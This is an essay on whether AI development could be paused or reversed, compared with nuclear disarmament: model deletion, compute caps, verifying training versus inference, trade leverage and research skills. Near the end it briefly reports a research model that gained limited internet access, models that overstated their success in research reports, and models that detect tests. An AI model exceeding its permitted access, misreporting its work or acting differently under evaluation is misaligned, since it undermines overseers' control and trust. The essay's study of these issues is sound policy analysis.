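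Some supporters of a pause want to destroy the most advanced models despite these problems. Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, they would limit the capability of permitted models so that a violator starting from the best one would need an estimated two or three years to reach a dangerous capability. That estimate is very uncertain, so aiming for two or three years would give a reasonable chance of at least one in practice. In September 2026, this reasoning led to a proposal to delete GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, among others, because they could help researchers build their successors.

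Under this proposal, governments could allow a stronger model if they cut the number of chips that anyone could hold, or allow more chips if they deleted another generation of models. If someone leaked a better training method, governments could delete the strongest remaining model to regain the lost time.

Open weights have already weakened the case for deleting those models. Less than two months after the proposal, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had outscored GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index. The closed models may still be better at what matters most, such as cyberattacks or AI research, but deleting them would gain much less time than it would have without open weights.

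Deletion would also do little if the developer could train the model again. Its engineers would still know how they built it, and they could hide the training code and data as easily as the weights. Repeating a run of 10^26 FLOP could take a month or several years, depending on how many chips they had, so controlling chips would account for most of the delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed.

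When Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015 under the nuclear deal, its stockpile shrank by that amount. A government that hands over a hard drive containing an AI model may still have the model, because it could have kept a copy.

Deleting models would also weaken security. AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to fix their software with the best tools before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Destroying the best closed models would end that advantage, while attackers would keep every open model and any hidden copies of the closed ones. Supporters of deletion believe that some of the models to be deleted are close to causing a catastrophe. If they are right, better tools for fixing software are a poor reason to keep those models.

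### Old capabilities and new ones

An agreement could aim to prevent an old capability from returning or a greater one from appearing. For nuclear weapons, the two aims are nearly the same, because even a bomb built to a 1945 design could be decisive in a disarmed world.

Preventing a state from regaining a capability it gave up is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. A state that had dismantled its last warhead would need weeks or months to build another, even with fissile material ready. A state with a hidden copy of a model and enough chips could have it running within hours, before almost any rival could respond. Inspectors could still limit how widely the state used the model by monitoring large data centers, but they could do little about uses that need only a few dozen chips.

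A capability that no model has yet reached is different, because there is no file to hide. A violator has to train a new model, which takes time and uses chips and electricity that inspectors can look for. Old models would make the work easier by acting as teachers or helping with research. But if the agreement had left them in service, honest countries would have them too, and a secret copy would give the violator no advantage over them.

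A deep rollback would change that, because a violator might be the only party that kept a model the others had deleted. The fewer capable models an agreement allows, the greater the advantage of a hidden copy, much as Kahn expected ten hidden bombs to matter more when rivals had none. Under a freeze at the current level, a violator would have to build something new to get ahead.

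## How does the civilian value of computing power change the bargain?

A violator that wanted to train a new model would probably already have the chips, because it would be using them legally to serve customers. Supporters of nuclear abolition can at least discuss closing the most dangerous civilian plants or putting them under international ownership. Taking either step with AI data centers would cost much more.

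Nuclear power supplies about 9% of the world's electricity, roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, worth about $190 billion at a wholesale price of $70 per megawatt-hour. France depends on it heavily, but other countries have managed without it. Japan got more than a quarter of its electricity from reactors before the Fukushima accident in 2011, and from September 2013 it ran none for almost two years, relying on large fuel imports. Abolishing nuclear weapons wouldn't even require closing the reactors. The enrichment plants that supply them, which could also make bomb material, sell roughly $10 billion of services a year.

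Anthropic spends about that much on computing every three months. Its compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute costs were 58% of the company's revenue that quarter, which implies revenue of about $17 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion a year, more than a third of the annual value of the world's nuclear electricity.

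Investment in AI is larger still. Anthropic's stock-market filing discloses about $800 billion in chip contracts (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Much of the demand comes from other businesses. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell its Claude models to their own customers (Strauss and O'Reilly 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*).

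### A weapon to count or an industry?

Economists call a technology general-purpose if most of the economy can use it, it keeps improving, and it leads people in other fields to invent things that depend on it. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. AI fits this description much better than nuclear fission does. The same AI model can write software, draft contracts and help design proteins, while nearly all of fission's civilian value comes from electricity, which other fuels can also supply.

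Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give this as a reason to reject any AI treaty. Their article, from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. One model could help with a court filing, a scam and a new protein within a single day, without any change that an inspector could see. In their view, countries are really competing over inputs such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy, so the United States should deny these to China rather than negotiate. (They disclose that Claude wrote most of this passage, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of them.)

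The example of the court filing and the scam shows why an inspector who counts models learns little about how people use them. Inspectors could still count chips, and Dodge and Hochberg's own policy requires governments to keep track of them, including those already sold. But unlike export controls, a treaty needs China's cooperation, and Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat.

They also think Beijing favors AI arms control because it would slow the United States down. Yet when leaders of American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. A government that expects AI to drive growth may think that limiting AI would hold back its economy.

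Dodge and Hochberg's stronger historical example is "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal that countries share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programs. A permitted AI industry poses the same danger more directly, because its equipment needs much less conversion for prohibited uses.

### Switching chips from customers to training

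Enriching uranium from 0.7% uranium-235 to the 4.5% suitable for a power station takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach the 90% used in bombs. A large reactor uses around 20 tonnes of this fuel a year. With further enrichment, that would yield enough material for about 30 bombs, and a big commercial plant could enrich enough for one bomb within days.

To make weapons-grade uranium, the operator of a civilian enrichment plant would first have to reconnect the pipes between centrifuges or run the uranium through them again in batches. Either way, the plant needs uranium that inspectors have already weighed and recorded. Inspectors also wipe surfaces in the plant and test the dust. A few particles can reveal enrichment beyond the declared level. Afterwards the state still has to turn the enriched gas into metal and build a bomb.

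Converting a data center takes less work. Engineers stop the software that answers customers and start the software that trains a model. They need data and code, but they can copy both, so inspectors have no stock of material to weigh. Companies already move chips between the two jobs. DeepSeek said in early 2025 that it used fewer chips for customers at night, when demand fell, and used the rest for research and training.

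Some fleets would be harder to convert than others. A large pre-training run needs fast connections between thousands of chips, while a small group of chips can serve customers. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that inference doesn't need the huge centralized sites that pre-training does. An agreement could therefore require companies to serve customers on hardware without fast links between groups of chips. To use that hardware for a large pre-training run, a violator would have to install new cables and switches, which inspectors could look for as they look for altered pipes.

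### Can inspectors tell training from inference?

Limiting data flow is one way to keep chips that serve customers from being used to train large models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes fitting simple devices to the cables of each server rack (a cabinet holding the equivalent of about 100 H100s) to check that data flows at less than 100 kilobytes a second. Text needs so little data that customers would hardly notice the limit. In late 2025 Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents and processed 480 trillion tokens of text a month. Spread evenly across racks, that is about 6,000 tokens, or around 20 kilobytes, a second for each rack.

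Racks that train a large model together have to exchange far more data. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full exchange at one byte per parameter would take nearly four months at 100 kilobytes a second, and ordinary training needs many thousands of exchanges. Even if the racks compressed the data a hundredfold, each exchange would take more than a day. But the limit would also rule out most video for honest companies, and they could not load a new permitted model onto a rack in reasonable time unless inspectors lifted the limit. Nor would it prevent training inside a single rack, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten months.

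A more basic difficulty is that modern training includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, software grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is the same work as answering a customer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* mentions suggestions that OpenAI trained its o3 model using many runs of an earlier model, o1. Model outputs for training are also getting cheaper to produce. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the cost of running models on one set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year.

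So an inspector may have to find out what happens to a model's answers. A company could save them for a later training run, or arrange for an apparent customer to generate them and send them back.

Researchers are developing ways to prove that a group of chips runs only permitted models, and Lui (2026) describes some of them in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. One is sampled recomputation, in which inspectors pick some of the recorded answers at random and rerun the requests on machines they trust. If the new answers match, the permitted model probably produced the old ones. Inspectors also have to account for the rest of the chips' time, or an operator could answer customers for half the day and train models for the other half. Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, would let the operator prove mathematically, without revealing customers' data, that the chips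 ran a declared computation.

Lui warns against relying too heavily on such methods. Checking that a training run obeys agreed limits is technically harder, but it would allow some training to continue. The MIRI draft would also need such checks, since it permits medium-sized training runs.

Sources disagree about how ready verification is. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify today or in the near future. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspections of whole laboratories already make a slowdown technically possible. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centers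 down, because the tools that would let them run again aren't ready.

How easily auditors can check the use of compute depends on who is trying to cheat. An auditor with an employee's access to a company's systems can probably work out how it divides its compute, especially if lying is a crime and staff can report it safely. A government that controls the building, the staff and the records could deceive the same auditor much more easily. *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026 by the AI forecasters at AI Futures Project, therefore treats embedded auditors as sufficient for American companies but recommends hardware checks, such as taps on network cables, before the United States and China rely on each other's declarations. It warns that without preparation, each country might temporarily have to shut down most of its AI chips.

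The civilian value lost to restraint therefore depends heavily on verification. If inspectors can confirm that a data center is only serving customers, an agreement has to stop only the research and training. Otherwise, it may have to stop service to customers too.

### Limiting research while customers keep their service

Several recent proposals would slow AI by changing what companies do with their chips rather than how many they have. According to *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to inference, and the technology investor David Sacks has also favored using more of it for products. The most detailed proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would cap the share of compute that a company uses for capabilities research, which includes training stronger models, running experiments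 to improve methods and producing training data.

The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long. For research jobs, it would also record the code and data, and which other jobs or AI agents each one started. For jobs that serve customers, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It would also keep transcripts, unless the customer has an agreement that forbids this.

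People and AI systems then sort the jobs by purpose, and the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. It might publish the results every two weeks, along with its estimated error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as something other than capabilities research. An independent auditor checks the disclosure, which also includes any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

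Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with an imaginary company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so their total falls from 66% to 20%. The numbers are made up, but the starting point looks realistic. According to Downing, most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers.

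Dean and Larsen acknowledge the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could use outside chips that its log doesn't cover, or label capabilities research as something else. They believe extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 20% could be using 26%, almost a third more than it declared.

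The proposal's announcement estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The announcement says a year is probably too little to prevent disaster and calls on governments to use the year to set up a more durable agreement.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips needs verified disclosure of how compute is allocated, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland also prefers capping research to simply delaying training runs, because better methods found during the delay would add to the overhang.

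A cap could also work alongside a rule that companies use only older models for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (elifland and romeo, 2026) favor combining the two if politics allows, because the cap slows research immediately and the older-model rule has more effect later. Companies may disclose some of their compute use without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its compute and letting outside evaluators monitor the figures.

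None of these rules takes chips away from anyone. If the imaginary company has a million H100-equivalents, the cap lets it use 200,000 of them for capabilities research, enough to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 145 days. If the agreement collapsed and the company went back to using 660,000, the same run would take 44 days. The AI Futures Project calls this overhang "dry tinder" and has responded by proposing mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement under which both sides would stand to lose their chips.

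### Would civilian AI weaken an agreement or protect it?

Civilian use of computing power gives powerful people a reason to oppose restraint. Perkovich and Acton worried that weapons laboratories would lobby to stay ready to rearm. An AI agreement would also affect chip makers, cloud companies and their customers. Some firms have several interests at once. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic buys computing power from the same companies that finance it and distribute its models. A firm with hundreds of billions of dollars in chip contracts needs growing sales to pay for them, and new models are a major source of growth.

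The civilian value of computing power also gives every country an innocent reason to keep the people and equipment it would need to resume restricted AI work. After nuclear abolition, a state that kept bomb-builders in practice and fissile material ready would have to explain itself. But large data centers, chip factories and thousands of AI engineers are ordinary parts of a modern economy, so an inspector could not tell from their presence whether the government plans to cheat.

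But the same value makes a partial agreement more attractive. Unlike a country that gives up its nuclear weapons, a country that gives up the next AI model can keep most of the benefit it already has. The AI Futures Project would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers so that they can keep earning revenue. The American think tank IFP holds that near-term policies in general should hardly slow the spread of existing AI. Such rules could even gain some business support, since companies could sell capacity that they now use for research. In Dean and Larsen's example, the compute serving customers grows by a factor of about two and a half. Companies would need enough new demand to use the added capacity, though, and prices might fall.

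Countries that depend on civilian AI also have more to lose if an agreement breaks down. A government considering breakout would have to expect its rivals to stop selling it chips, cut off its access to their models, or attack its data centers. Cutting off models works immediately, but only against countries that depend on foreign models. China has its own models, and its existing chips would run for years without new deliveries. The threat is therefore strongest against the countries least able to build frontier AI, and weaker against China, the country the United States most wants to restrain.

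### Trade as leverage

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual agreement. The obvious restrictions would be on advanced chips and cloud computing, because American companies dominate both and Chinese industry wants them. Nuclear disarmament has no close equivalent, because suppliers can withhold reactor fuel but a large country has other ways to make electricity.

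China can answer American trade restrictions with its own. It controls much of the world's capacity to process rare earths, which American manufacturers need for defense systems and other advanced products. Zhang (2026) points out that each government sees the other's dependence as bargaining power. This might help an agreement, since each side could punish the other for cheating, but it also means that Washington can't restrict trade without harming the United States too.

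The American advantage will probably also shrink. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the view of American chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated, partly because smuggling through third countries is profitable. Even Dodge and Hochberg, who want to put as much pressure on China as possible, cite estimates that the chokepoints have a half-life of only five to ten years. An agreement meant to last for decades couldn't depend on them for its full duration.

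Chips are probably more useful for getting China to sign an agreement than for making it comply 20 years later. Washington could offer to relax export controls in return for inspections, and threaten to restore them if China cheated. That would require a consistent policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes American controls as caught between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, and predicts an outcome somewhere between the two.

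### Europe's case for AI latency

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) recommend that Europe deliberately develop "AI latency", the capacity to produce a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis without running a frontier program in normal times. They consider the alternatives worse because a fully European set of chips, data centers and software might cost $300 billion and take a decade, while buying foreign AI would leave Europe without a fallback if the supplier cut it off.

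Ward-Jackson and McBride base their proposal for Europe on Japan, which has a large nuclear industry and enough technical skill to build weapons fairly quickly but has never built them. Europe would adapt open-weight models, share data and computing facilities, and train people in every stage of building a model. Governments would practice switching between AI suppliers and agree in advance on what would trigger a full-scale effort, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of access to a foreign model that critical industries use. Ward-Jackson and McBride compare this agreement to NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

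They wrote about Europe's dependence on foreign AI, not about evading a treaty, and a good-enough model would be well behind the frontier. The MIRI draft would still prohibit much of the work, because it bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Other governments would also find AI latency harder to object to than Japan's plutonium. Japan owns roughly 45 tonnes of plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, and has struggled to find a civilian use for it. But European engineers who adapt AI models would be doing ordinary commercial work.

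Such programs would become more popular each time Washington used access to chips or models to put pressure on other countries, because those countries would have more reason to prepare replacements. An agreement could reduce that incentive by guaranteeing its members permitted models and chips, much as Perkovich and Acton suggest guaranteeing fuel for countries that give up enrichment. But Europe would probably not rely on a guarantee of AI services unless the suppliers were in more than one country.

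## Could the people and companies that build AI be kept from starting again?

Nuclear weapons designers work in state laboratories. They need security clearances, can't publish their most important work, and have few other employers who want their skills. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, compete for the same engineers. The eight Google researchers who published the transformer design in 2017 had all left the company by 2023, most of them to found start-ups. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. California, where much of the industry is based, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. Knowledge of how to build frontier models has therefore spread across many firms, and any agreement would have to deal with people who could take it elsewhere.

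### Do bomb-makers lose their skills?

Perkovich and Acton's suggestion that bomb-making skill might fade after abolition draws on a 1995 article by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, also a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that history shows fissile material and good drawings are not enough for a country to build a bomb quickly, because some of what a bomb-maker needs to know can't be written down.

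In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. By 1945 Los Alamos had around 3,000 technical staff. Engineering caused most of the unexpected trouble. The staff had to learn to mould plutonium, cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, and detonate them at many points at almost the same moment.

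Later nuclear programs took years even with detailed knowledge of a working bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original project. Britain, which had more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, set out to copy the same bomb in 1947. It took five years and had to change the design. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and then spent several years mastering it.

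MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapon designers. Their computer programs ran to as many as a million lines, but they counted a prediction as good if the real explosion came within 25% of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put the necessary judgment into a classified textbook and failed. In the late 1980s the United States had only about 50 good designers, and it stopped nuclear testing in 1992. By 2005, according to Linton Brooks, the official in charge of the weapons laboratories, the people still working there who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus. Most of them could retire the next day, according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*.

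MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that after a long enough gap, lost skill would slow even a former nuclear power with complete records. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, makes this loss of skill part of a wider plan in which countries also dismantle the institutions and supply networks behind their weapons.

The evidence has weaknesses, some of which MacKenzie and Spinardi point out themselves. Most early programs had to produce fissile material as well as design a bomb, so the time they took doesn't show how hard the design was. Some of the designers also opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress the value of experience. Later programs could buy equipment that the first ones had to invent. Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant software, but it still had no bomb in 1991 after about 15 years. A shortage of skilled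 people was one reason, though Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with fissile material could make a crude bomb from things like kitchen mixing bowls and commercial explosives, though he later put his name to a more cautious assessment. An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s supports his earlier view. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how three young physicists with no weapons experience designed a credible bomb there from unclassified sources. But when they wanted to run a test, they sent a written description to anonymous weapon designers, who calculated the result for them. Because they had this expert help and never had to cast any plutonium, the experiment doesn't show that a team could build a bomb without practical skill.

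### Would AI skills fade?

Frontier AI also depends on skills that people learn by practice. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large training runs, so a researcher needs judgment about which ones to try at scale. Engineers learn to handle the problems that arise in large runs mainly by working on such runs.

Few people have this experience. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 listed contributors to six leading models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Because some companies publish no such list, Scher and colleagues also estimated the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory, thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute". But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. The MIRI draft estimates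 that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research it would restrict. Governments could keep track of that many people, but even 5,000 is about 100 times the number of good American bomb designers in the late 1980s.

Under the MIRI draft, many of these people would stay in practice. They would keep large clusters running for customers, build specialised systems, and carry out approved training runs of up to 10^24 FLOP. They would lose practice only at the largest training runs and at inventing new methods. A rough nuclear equivalent would be letting former weapon designers keep exploding small bombs of an old design.

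AI developers can also preserve more of what they know. A training run is a computer program, and companies can store its code, settings and logs. No step depends on a craft like machining plutonium. If a company resumed frontier training after a ten-year pause, it would probably spend months relearning, mostly because it would have new hardware and few people who remembered the largest runs. This is a guess, since no frontier company has stopped long enough to find out.

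### Checking that nobody does forbidden research

If people would keep their skills, an agreement has to control how they use them. The MIRI draft would ban or monitor research on better training methods for general AI, on decentralised training, and on better AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures governments could use to check that others were obeying such rules, although a few prevent violations rather than detect them. The possible violators include secret state projects, established companies, and academics working on their own.

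| Target | Main measures | What they could show | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects (8 measures) | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, lie detectors, stings | That a project exists and who is involved | Research needs few chips, so there is little to find |
| Known AI organisations (12) | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring of work devices, review of plans and papers, signed statements from staff | Forbidden work disguised as permitted work | Staff could do the work somewhere else |
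| Declared chips (5) | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what models are asked to do, lists of approved models | New methods or forbidden experiments | They don't cover hidden chips |
| Spread of research tools (3) | Limits on models that can do AI research, better security for models, methods and data | Very little, but they leave a violator with less to work with | Capable states can steal models and methods |

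Research needs little compute, which is a serious problem. Scher cites a finding by Peter Barnett that developers came up with about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight H100-equivalents. That is less than half of what the MIRI draft lets people keep unregistered, so someone could do much of this research without owning an illegal cluster.

The results of secret research are easier to catch, because a violator who invents a better method on a few hidden chips will probably want to use it on many more. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of every training run on monitored clusters and look for methods that weren't known before the agreement. This would keep secret discoveries off the largest data centers, but it wouldn't stop a state with a big enough hidden data center.

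Inside known companies, AI systems could read the code and experiment logs and alert human inspectors only to suspected violations, which would help protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the company had handed over all its code and that the AI reviewer couldn't be tricked. Resident auditors are a more familiar idea, as the American nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could also test a company's models for improvements that the permitted work can't explain. But they would need the company to give them the model, and newer models can increasingly detect tests.

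Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding secret projects. The American securities regulator pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would offer informants and their families asylum, and would cancel any nondisclosure agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation.

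American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent mistreatment, but this would also let a cheating government hear what its researchers told the other side. Lie detector tests could add a little information. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take them, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable.

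If an interview or a tip pointed to a building, the other parties could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the draft requires the Executive Council to agree by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. Scher suggests that an international judge could approve searches instead. The treaty banning chemical weapons doesn't let a country refuse a challenge inspection, but no member has ever asked for one.

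Criminalizing the research would deter many people who don't expect to be caught. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Ten percent of 5,000 people would still be 500, over three times the number Luan trusted to lead such work. A few hundred people scattered around the world would achieve much less than the same number at one company, but a government could bring them together in secret.

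### The cost to civil liberties

Perkovich and Acton worried about the privacy of former bomb designers, and an AI agreement would affect many more people. Governments would monitor where former AI researchers worked. Some researchers might have to use monitored computers, leave their phones outside the office, and get approval before publishing. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials could interfere with harmless work, because it is hard to predict what a line of research will lead to.

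It isn't clear how far the United States government may go in restricting publication. In 1979 officials tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. They eventually dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether blocking such an article violates free speech. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the lawsuit drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. A government that tried to suppress a paper on AI training could have the same trouble.

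Whistleblower programs would probably reveal more about the United States than about China. An American engineer who suspected a secret project could go to a lawyer, a journalist or a member of Congress. A Chinese engineer would run a much greater personal risk, and a promise of asylum only helps someone who can get out of the country, so Washington would have to rely more on its spies.

Governments could also reduce the temptation to join a secret project by helping researchers find legal work. In 1994 the United States and its partners set up a center to keep former Soviet weapon scientists in peaceful jobs. An AI agreement would leave plenty of legal jobs for skilled engineers, so governments might not need to pay for all of those jobs.

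### What companies will do and what governments can make them do

AI companies have shown they can stop work briefly. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (how reliably its models behave as intended). Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

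In both cases the company chose what to stop and for how long, and kept its chips, staff and methods. The pauses are good evidence that a large developer can stop training without collapsing, but weak evidence that it would accept a halt lasting years, especially if a competitor kept going.

Governments can force companies to do more. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Buntz's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was still unavailable to the public two weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of partners. OpenAI had limited the release at the government's request. Anthropic's models returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government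 now has a licensing system in practice, even though the president's executive order on AI disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The US government has more power over AI companies than the specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable suggested, at least over who may use a finished model. Stopping the research behind the next model is harder. Export law could restrict some of this research, because telling a foreign colleague about a controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. But it wouldn't stop American citizens from working together. Under the MIRI draft, countries would be expected to change their laws where necessary.

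Private ownership could make secret cheating riskier for a government, because the government would have to involve managers and engineers who might object, resign or talk, and some of them would have friends at other companies. The Soviet and Chinese bomb programs faced less of this problem. But private ownership would help a government that left the agreement openly. The companies would have customers and investors waiting for better models, so the government would probably only have to lift the ban to restart development.

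### Are models replacing the researchers?

The argument so far assumes that AI research needs people. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that by May 2026 most of the people Clark met at frontier laboratories were writing all their code through AI systems. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the routine work between major breakthroughs, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction. It added that no model could yet design its own successor without human help. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's statements, and also that Sol did this post-training from a fairly vague instruction.

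Writing code is only part of research. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought experienced judgment was the part most likely to disappear. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure something close to it in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. They also recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. A model that reached the same score with half the experimental compute counted as twice as good.

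Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. There were only three experts per problem on average, so the best of them may not have been among the world's best. The test also supplied the problems, and deciding what to work on is an important part of a researcher's judgment.

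Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) set a task that required more originality, and the results were much worse. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their success in their reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method. They already knew about that method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

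To test how well models choose between research ideas, Anthropic collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched the same choices 60% of the time at its highest effort setting, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These results are fairly consistent. Models have become very good at working through problems they are given, but the ones tested so far are much worse at finding new ideas or recognising promising ones. That weakness would hinder a violator trying to go beyond anything built before, but it would matter much less to one rebuilding a model that companies had to delete under an agreement, because people had already invented the necessary methods.

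This changes what MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument implies for AI. They observed that documents are easy to copy, while people have to develop tacit skills again. If a model has learned some of a researcher's judgment, anyone who copies its weights copies that judgment too, and it isn't lost through retirement or lack of practice.

Scher would therefore like an agreement to stop developers from building models that can automate AI research. One option is to limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research. This would also make new models worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for, and it wouldn't affect existing models.

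### Starting again in secret and in the open

A secret bomb program needs many people with unusual jobs. Britain had more than 1,000 people on weapons work alone by 1952. A secret AI project could be smaller and hire most of its staff from ordinary engineering jobs. DeepSeek listed only 199 contributors to DeepSeek-V3. Today a secret project would still need some skilled people, and any of them might talk. Scher points out that once models can do most of the research, the project will need only compute. Interviews and whistleblower rewards would then be much less useful, and inspectors would have to depend more on finding chips. They could monitor the models on declared chips more closely than they could decently monitor people, but a secret project would use hidden chips. Secret rearmament is therefore somewhat harder to prevent with AI than with nuclear weapons, and it will get harder as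 models improve.

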